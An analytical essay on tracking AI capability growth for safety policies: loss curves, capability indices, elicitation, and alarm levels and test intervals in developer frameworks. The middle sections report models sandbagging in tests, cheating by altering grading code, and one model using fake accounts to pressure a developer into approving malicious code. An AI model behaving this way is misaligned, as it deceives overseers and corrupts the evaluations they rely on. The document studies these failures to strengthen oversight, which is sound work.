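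Anthropic answered with its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published for the same reason as Pachocki, to help developers agree on a shared measure. Each company used its own code as the test text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, notes that readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values.

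Even a shared text would not make the values comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Model A has a loss of 0.9 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English or code). Model B has a loss of 0.8 and its tokens average 3 bytes. B looks better. But B has to make more predictions to get through the same text, so the fair comparison is loss per byte:

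Model A: 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225 nats per byte

Model B: 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.267 nats per byte

On a 1,200-byte file, model A makes 300 predictions with a total loss of 270 nats, while model B makes 400 with a total loss of 320. A is the better predictor because its total loss on the same file is lower, even though B has the lower average loss per prediction (0.8 nats, compared with 0.9 for A).

Differences in tokenization complicate comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. That seems right, as long as everyone publishes the byte counts.

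A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also distort one company's series over time. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, the chart understates the improvement between those models. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

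The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possible distortion, that recent models have trained more heavily on code. A loss measured on code could then fall faster than the model's general ability to predict text improves. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose weights anyone can download. The losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's mix of training data could still be unusual.

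Loss on code doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, but it has a floor, because programmers choose names and comments somewhat arbitrarily and no model can predict every choice. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, and as a model nears it, large gains in ability may show up as tiny changes in loss.

### What loss misses

The largest omission is everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and a model's written reasoning. Kaplan showed how much this matters by setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's index. The figures are as oaoage tabulated them:

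| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. Anthropic estimated that its own best models improved by about 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, its spring 2026 model. At that rate, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 is more than a year of improvement that can't be seen in their losses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

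GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. So developers can't use loss even to detect when a finished model has reached a given capability level, unless they also know how much further training it received.

Kaplan's examples cover only a handful of models, and someone who wanted to make the point would pick striking ones. Ivanov studied the relationship more systematically in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers, then predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that growth (52%) was not reflected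 in lower loss. Ivanov wasn't sure that this figure would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

The share also doesn't have to stay at half. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Then in 2026 the loss began to fall much faster. A company that tracked only its loss would have seen little progress from 2023 to 2025, even though its models learned to reason in those years.

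### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

One could object that this work is pointless because AI capability has no natural unit. Two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram one, but there is no equivalent way to add two weak models together and compare them with a strong one. The intervals on a capability index depend on the analyst's choice of a logistic curve, and a differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Time horizons have a real unit, but it is a unit of human time. Loss is also a real quantity, but its relationship to ability is unclear. When OpenAI published its series, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

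The choice of scale can change how large an increase in time horizon appears. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, because it added about seven hours to a horizon of just under five. The same step was 1.3 doublings, after a dozen or so earlier ones. Hardly anyone would defend the first description, but rejecting it requires a judgment about AI that the measurements don't provide.

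The choice of scale can also change the lead time. Suppose the horizon has grown from four hours to eight in seven months, and a developer has set a threshold at 32 hours. From the same data, someone who expects the horizon to keep doubling every seven months would predict a crossing in 14 months, while someone who expects it to keep growing by four hours every seven months would predict one in 42 months.

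The objection is weaker against a sudden change of pace. Call the level on one scale y, and suppose that a second scale is some smooth function of it, f(y). Then:

speed on the second scale = f′(y) × speed on the first

The factor f′(y) converts speed on one scale to speed on the other, and it varies with the level y. The level is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so the factor is also the same and cancels out of the ratio of the two speeds. If speed doubles at that moment on one scale, it doubles on the other. Over longer periods the factor changes, and a steady trend on one scale can be a slowdown or explosive growth on another. A smooth change of scale can therefore curve a straight trend line, but it can't create a sudden change in slope.

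This helps less than one might hope, because new leading models appear only every few months, and with so few points a sharp corner looks much like a gradual bend. A scale can also have corners of its own where its makers joined one set of tests to another. A rule such as "twice the baseline trend" is incomplete until it specifies the scale and fixes the tests behind it.

### Whether agreement between scales helps

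The usual reply to the objection is to compare several imperfect scales, since an acceleration that came only from how one index spaces its points should not appear on a measure built differently. In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from mathematics tests, and another made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, while WeirdML showed no acceleration. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

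The scales agree less closely on the date and size of the acceleration. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 on ECI and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The growth rate rose by 90% on ECI and by 40% on the time horizon. Both scales usefully show that growth accelerated in 2024, but a threshold of, say, 1.5 times the earlier rate would have been crossed only on ECI.

The scales may also agree because they share the same faults. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can mark the answers. Companies use such tasks for reinforcement learning for the same reason. Because their tasks are similar, the three measures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for as much. Its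 steady trend could mean that the acceleration was narrow, but it could also mean very little, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Both scales could also share a subtler fault if their tests became more sensitive to the same improvement in a model. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate on a task that takes ten such steps in a row then rises from 35% to 60%. METR's set contains both very short and much longer tasks, and the benchmarks behind ECI shifted towards multi-step problems around 2024. If the fitted curves don't fully allow for this difference in sensitivity, steady progress would appear to speed up on both scales as models moved from tasks with few steps to tasks with many, at about the time that reasoning models arrived.

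One known fault works in the opposite direction. On METR's trend, horizons passed through Fithian's easy stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, in the years up to spring 2024. If that stretch was easier than it looks on the chart, growth before 2024 was slower than METR's line suggests, and correcting for this would make the later acceleration larger.

Better evidence comes from splitting the index by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in 2026 that the 2024 acceleration on ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. A sudden bend in the scale itself should have affected both companies when their models reached the same score, and a change in the benchmarks should have affected both on the same date. The different dates suggest that something changed inside the companies.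 However, the data for each company are sparse, and the comparison does not rule out that the scale had tilted towards reasoning, which would have favoured whichever company trained for reasoning first.

Pretraining loss is a more independent check, because nobody has to choose tasks, time human workers or fit a logistic curve. It has also moved differently from the other scales. In 2024, when ECI and time horizons sped up, OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss broke from its trend while ECI and METR's index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note of December 5. In the note, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as a long written chain of reasoning. Loss, which scores one token at a time, would not measure that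 difference. METR offered this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

If the hypothesis is right, a model can become much better at prediction before it learns to use that improvement on long tasks, and later training might then quickly teach it to do so. A developer would benefit from tracking loss separately instead of averaging it into an index, where a steep fall in one series could go unnoticed among hundreds of steady ones.

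## Testing so that a model's ability is not underestimated

Capability indices and time horizons are both based on test results, so a model that performs below its ability on the tests is rated too low on either scale. In the January case, the developer judged its model correctly, but later growth made that judgment outdated. The judgment would have been wrong from the start if the model could already guide a graduate through the work and the tests had failed to show it.

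A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure does not prove that it cannot, because the model may have lacked a tool, run out of computing time, refused, been given a broken task or held back on purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least as much as it did in the tests. A developer that wants to release a model without stronger safeguards needs an upper bound, a reason to believe that the model can do no more than that.

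### Tests that hold a model back

Most tests of practical skill run a model inside a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to tools such as a debugger and returns the results. Barnett and Thiergart use results from CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, to show how much a weak scaffold can lower a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With Project Naptime, a later scaffold from Google, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Testers can often spot a weak scaffold by reading transcripts in which the model chooses the right approach but fails because it can't run the program it needs to inspect. They can then supply the missing tool and test again.

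Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that future models might depend less on scaffolds. Models still depend on the computing time they get for each task, which testers usually limit by capping the number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of this cap, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

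Researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published tests usually allow. They raised the limit for each attempt from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 1 million to 10 million on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When a model had filled most of its context window, it replaced its earlier work with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

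Scores on both benchmarks and on TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, kept rising well past the usual budgets. Extra tokens raised scores less on some other benchmarks, but repeated submissions raised scores on all five that the team compared. Newer models usually did better than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

A small fixed token budget can hide growth. Suppose an old model scores 40% with either 1 million or 10 million tokens, while its successor scores 45% with 1 million and 65% with 10 million. Testing both models at 1 million tokens shows a gain of 5 points, while testing both at 10 million shows a gain of 25. Raising the budget from one model to the next can overstate growth, because part of the measured gain then comes from the extra tokens.

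McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting each model's score as a function of the computing time it used, and comparing model generations at the same budgets over a wide range. If the score is still rising when the model reaches its token limit, the test hasn't found the limit of the model's ability. A flat curve suggests that it has but doesn't establish it, because a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve.

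Refusals are easier to notice. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline a test question, and an automatic grader will mark this as wrong. If a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 60 of the others right, it scores 60%, although it was right on 86% of the questions it attempted. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes its members' common practice, which includes checking whether low scores come from refusals. Testers can also use a version of the model without safety training, which is a good idea anyway because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

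Flawed tasks lower every model's score. If a fifth of the tasks in a test have a wrong answer key or a missing file, a model that solves 85% of the sound ones scores 68% and misses a pass mark of 70%. A task may be flawed if strong models all fail it. Someone then has to work through it by hand, which doesn't always show whether the task or the model is at fault. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. Such a failure reflects the model's ability if a skilled person would have understood the instructions, but a flaw in the task if they were ambiguous.

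### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means that a model hides its true ability in a test. A model might do this to pursue a goal of its own, but training can also cause it by accident. A developer may try to erase dangerous knowledge but only teach the model not to show it, or may train a model not to refuse requests and find that it gives poor answers instead.

Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 questions out of 100 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer by guessing is about one in a thousand, so a patient who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this idea on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather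 than avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the second option will score about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. Testers could catch this by counting how often the model picks each position, but a model that made more natural mistakes would escape both checks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested whether evaluators, the blue team, could detect a model that hides its ability. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that the ability was there. The other three were not trained to underperform. The red team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing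 double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Coin flips would have averaged two and a half correct. Sandbaggers were especially hard to catch when they had learned to imitate the answers of a real but weaker model.

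In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it also improved some of the honest models, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

For a capability threshold, this result is more encouraging than the blue team's score, because a developer can train a model on a few correct answers and use the higher score without knowing whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training in the short term. They caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Both of their sandbaggers also came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. The method also needs a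 correct answer to train on, and as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply one for a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered.

METR also looks for sandbagging in what a model writes as it reasons. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. These checks depend on the developer's cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four companies, testers had access to internal models and their unedited reasoning. Even with full access, reading a model's reasoning wouldn't reveal sandbagging that the model carries out without writing about it, and the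 red team's models sandbagged this way.

A model that can tell a test from real use could perform below its ability, or behave better, only when it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this came from improved training or from greater awareness of being tested. If greater awareness was the cause, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

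That dispute is about conduct, but a low score on a test of ability is open to the same doubt. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

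### Leaked answers and cheating

Scores can also be too high. If test questions and their answers end up in the training data, a model can repeat them from memory. Suppose that a share c of the answers has leaked, that the model remembers all of these, and that it would solve a share q of the other questions:

observed score = c + (1 − c) × q

A model that can solve half of a test's questions without help scores 65% if it has also memorized leaked answers to 30% of the questions. Developers can search the training data for the questions. Outsiders usually can't, but they can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops.

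Cheating has become a larger problem as models have begun working with real software. A model might, for example, find the expected output in a file or alter the program that marks its work. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a model had passed 50% of those tasks, excluding that share of its successes would lower its pass rate to 42%. METR concluded in 2025 that models cheated even though they were aware that users didn't want them to.

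Reading the model's reasoning works fairly well here. METR gave models clues to tasks they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

It is less clear how to score the cases of cheating that a monitor finds. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. This is why estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed so widely. The best remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the task again.

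Lenient marking can inflate a score even when a model doesn't cheat. In 2025, METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. For a developer deciding on safeguards, an inflated score is usually the safer error, because it leads to unnecessary protection. But it can still set off a false rate alarm if a new model cheats more often than the last one.

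### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the testers have dealt with all these problems and a model still fails a task 30 times in a row. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of 30 failures = (1 − p)³⁰

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 10%, but they can't put it any lower, because a model with a 9.5% success rate would still fail all 30 attempts 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

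An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, testers who try 30 times have a 21% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

How much retrying helps depends on the attack. Someone trying to break into a computer can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and may be able to make thousands of attempts with little effort. Growing a pathogen may take weeks per attempt, and the attacker may not learn which step went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues told the model in half of their test runs whether each answer was correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where the model could use it to guide its search for a better answer.

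An average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never the rest. The chance of at least one success in thirty attempts at a randomly chosen task is 96% in the first case and 10% in the second. Testers should therefore give results for each task, including the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts.

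### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's ability, but that even more thorough testing can't establish an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the best a model can do. A model that fails a task might still succeed with better tools, more training or a new way of using it. Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve this, because a model that lacks one skill may learn it from material in its prompt while it works. Testers may also never think of the attack that a model would be good at.

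This is strictly correct, but it also applies to most claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a drug has no serious side effects. A developer needs to know how likely it is that someone will get much more out of a model than the testers did. If several capable teams have tried hard and their last improvements added little, a large hidden ability becomes less likely. But the AISI results make this less reassuring for new models, because the gains from extra computing time can grow from one generation to the next.

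When testing for misuse, developers only have to draw out more of a model's ability than an attacker could. They have advantages in doing this, including access to models without safety training and the ability to train a model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that developers can draw out more than an attacker, but doubt that current tests do, particularly when the attacker is a state with large resources. The developers' advantage also mostly disappears if someone steals the weights.

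The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to argue that a model is safe enough without finding its absolute limit.

- A relative assessment compares the model with an earlier one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently does worse on biology benchmarks, it probably adds little biological risk. This is cheap, but it can't clear a model that is more capable than all those before it.
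- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts consider essential to the harm, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. A model that lacks the skill leaves the bottleneck in place, provided the experts chose the right one.
- A threat simulation has novices carry out a large part of a harmless version of the attack, some with the model and some without. This measures what people can actually get out of it. Small studies can easily miss an effect, however. If 5 novices out of 20 succeed with the model and 2 out of 20 without it, a lead at least that large would arise by luck about one time in five.

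Developers can also make the safety buffer large enough to cover later elicitation gains, or activate safeguards as a precaution when they can't rule out that a model has reached a given capability level.

These answers are weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Testers then have to match what the model could do on its own initiative, which may include abilities that no human managed to draw out. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but listed as a limitation that they might be stronger than it believed.

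METR's review of that report shows how much can depend on such a claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove passages, but removed nothing.

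If limited ability is the main reason to consider a model safe, underestimating its ability also means underestimating the risk. In June, METR tested Mythos 5, one of the models that the August report covered, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound on the model's ability by testing alone. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model had made poor choices on an open-ended research task, its results roughly fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had supplied a little supporting evidence.

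By September, METR was relying mainly on evidence from the developer. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests itself. This was a sensible use of ten working days, but any weakness in Anthropic's elicitation can carry over into METR's assessment. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the abilities needed for sabotage.

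Some of the developer's evidence no longer comes from capability tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had mastered most of its tests of autonomy, and its case that they posed very little risk from automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had access to extensive internal data for the August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

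## Setting the alarm level and the time between tests

A developer has to act before its tests show that a model has reached the capability threshold. How much earlier depends on how fast its models improve and how long the developer takes to notice and respond. It can calculate the alarm level from estimates of both.

### Working backwards from the threshold

Suppose the safeguards have to be ready on the day a model crosses the threshold. The company must start building them some months before that, and it must have tested the model and analysed the results by then. The model may also have passed the alarm level the day after the previous round of tests, in which case nobody will notice until the next round. The model keeps improving all this time. On a logarithmic scale, therefore:

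alarm level = threshold − growth rate × (test interval + analysis time + preparation time) − elicitation gain − error margin

The scale counts doublings, so the growth rate is in doublings per month, and subtracting one doubling means dividing the ordinary figure by two.

The growth rate comes from the trend in earlier models' results. The developer chooses the test interval, and the figure to use is the longest gap its policy allows, not the average.

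Analysis time covers running the tests, interpreting them and reaching a decision. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish this within about a month of a model qualifying for full testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, is stricter. If a company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt development until it can.

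Preparation time is harder to estimate. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control for its next level of safeguards, including hardware procurement and decoy model weights. It already had many of them, and only the missing ones count towards preparation time. But it expected the new level to need roughly 5–10% of its employees, and a company can't hire and train that many security staff in a few weeks.

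The elicitation gain is how much more capability someone could get from the same model in the months after the test. In 2025, Anthropic left headroom for customers who fine-tune a model and thieves who steal one, but called such effects "very difficult" to estimate. If the growth rate already reflects better tools and prompting, the developer should subtract only the gains beyond that trend, to avoid counting the same gain twice.

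The error margin depends on how precise the scale is. An error that raises or lowers every score by the same factor does no harm if the threshold is itself a score on that test, because the threshold shifts by the same factor. The error does matter if the developer set the threshold in another way, such as by expert judgment about how long a dangerous project would take.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours, and its models' horizons double every four months. It tests every three months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs four months to build safeguards, for a total of eight months. Horizons double twice in that time, so the alarm level is 100 ÷ 2² = 25 hours, before accounting for elicitation gains and measurement error.

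In the worst case, a model's horizon passes 25 hours the day after a test. The next test, three months later, measures it at 42 hours. By the time the analysis is finished, the horizon is 50 hours. The safeguards are ready four months after that, just as the horizon reaches 100 hours.

Suppose that horizons start to double every two months, and the developer leaves its alarm at 25 hours. The model then goes from the alarm level to the threshold in only four months. The next test finds a horizon of 71 hours, which grows to 100 by the time the analysis ends. The developer starts building safeguards when it already needs them, and by the time it finishes, the horizon is 400 hours. The alarm should have been at 100 ÷ 2⁴ = 6.25 hours. Doubling the growth rate squares the required ratio of threshold to alarm level, here from 4 to 16.

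By the time the company notices the speed-up, its best model may already be past 6.25 hours. If so, the alarm goes off as soon as someone redoes the calculation, even though the model is still below the old alarm level.

The company could try to shorten the eight months instead. Continuous testing would cut three months, but capability would still double two and a half times in the remaining five, so the alarm would have to be set at about 18 hours. Building the safeguards in advance would cut four months, and the alarm could stay at 25 hours.

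If the test can also be off by a factor of two, a model that scores 12.5 hours may have a true horizon of 25. The alarm then has to go off at 12.5 hours if growth is slow, or at about 3.1 hours if it is fast. If the company also expects better tools to lengthen the horizon by 50%, these levels fall to 8.3 and 2.1 hours.

Whether a twofold margin is enough depends on how often the developer will accept a late alarm. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling, an alarm with no margin would come too late half the time in the worst case described above. A twofold margin reduces this to about 2%. Adding a second doubling makes the chance negligible, but at the slower growth rate it also sets off the alarm another four months earlier.

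The alarm level also has to lie in a range that the tests can measure. METR's task set has so few very long tasks that it measures a time horizon of 12.5 hours much more precisely than one of 25 hours.

### The rules developers have used

No developer has published a calculation that includes all these terms. The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind come closest, and both once included figures for the time between tests and the buffer.

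| Policy | When to test or report | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aim to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
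| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test at a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No figure; staff make informal forecasts |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Test "regularly", and when a model may show an exceptional increase | Adjustable alert threshold |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | No figure |
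| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Assess a new model fully before its first external deployment, and again after certain material increases in capability | Adjustable alert threshold |

With Anthropic's 2023 figures, the buffer would last 9.8 months at ninefold yearly growth. A model that passed the alarm level just after a test would go unnoticed for up to three of those months, leaving 6.8 for analysis and safeguards. If growth were twice as fast, the buffer would last 4.9 months, leaving 1.9.

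If Anthropic had kept the sixfold buffer when it lengthened the interval in 2024, these figures would have fallen to 3.8 months and 1.1 months. At the faster rate, the fourfold trigger comes before the six-month one. If analysis took a month, a developer at the faster rate would have had a few days to build its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's first version left no lead time in the worst case, because the buffer was the same size as the test interval. A model that just missed the pass mark could grow sixfold and reach the threshold by the next test. If a model passed the early warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take further steps such as running more precise tests. A pause can make up for the missing lead time, but only if the company carries it out.

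In the main text of the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the figures with "regularly" and introduced the alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. This is the right response to the faster growth in the worked example, where the alarm had to move from 25 hours to 6.25. But the word "may" leaves the company free to do neither, and without published figures outsiders can't tell when it should act.

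Other developers rely more on events than on the calendar. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff use them, and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. If a model from Magic, a developer of coding models, exceeds 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, the company has to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests before it develops the model much further.

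A score like Magic's uses an ability that is easy to test as the alarm for one that is hard to test. Anthropic did something similar for automated research in 2025. It considered both of its research thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to have its next level of security in place or nearly ready by then.

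A lower threshold can also serve as the alarm for a higher one. The think tank IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, tentatively suggests setting one safety level's threshold at a hundredth of the risk of the next. To turn that gap into a lead time, a developer would need to know how quickly risk rises with ability, which is much harder to estimate than the growth of a test score.

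### Missed tests and the dropped buffer

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its policy after the first year and reported several shortfalls. One was that it finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that the policy was ambiguous about the interval. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

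The three days hardly mattered, because effective compute that grows ninefold a year rises by only about 2% in that time. The remedy added three months, in which effective compute rises by 73%.

Anthropic had a better argument for the longer interval than the missed deadline. It found that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic thought there was little risk that these gaps had led it to seriously underestimate its models' abilities.

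Under the formula, a longer interval is worthwhile only if the extra time improves the tests enough to offset the growth it allows. At ninefold yearly growth, three extra months use up a factor of 1.7 of the buffer, so better testing has to reduce the elicitation gain and the error margin by a combined factor of at least 1.7. This was plausible in 2024, given how much a better scaffold could raise a model's score. At twice the growth rate, the same three months use up a factor of 3, which better testing is less likely to offset. A fixed six-month interval therefore becomes harder to justify as growth speeds up.

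The sixfold buffer caused Anthropic more trouble than the deadline. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish that a model was sixfold below the threshold. Anthropic relied on observations and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't produce predictions it was confident in. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later. In the revised policy, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

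Anthropic was honest to admit that it was unsure how large the buffer should be, but that uncertainty is a reason to leave a larger one. It could have kept the sixfold figure as a minimum and added to it wherever its predictions were poor. Informal forecasts may be just as accurate, but they give nobody a way to check afterwards whether the company left the margin it promised.

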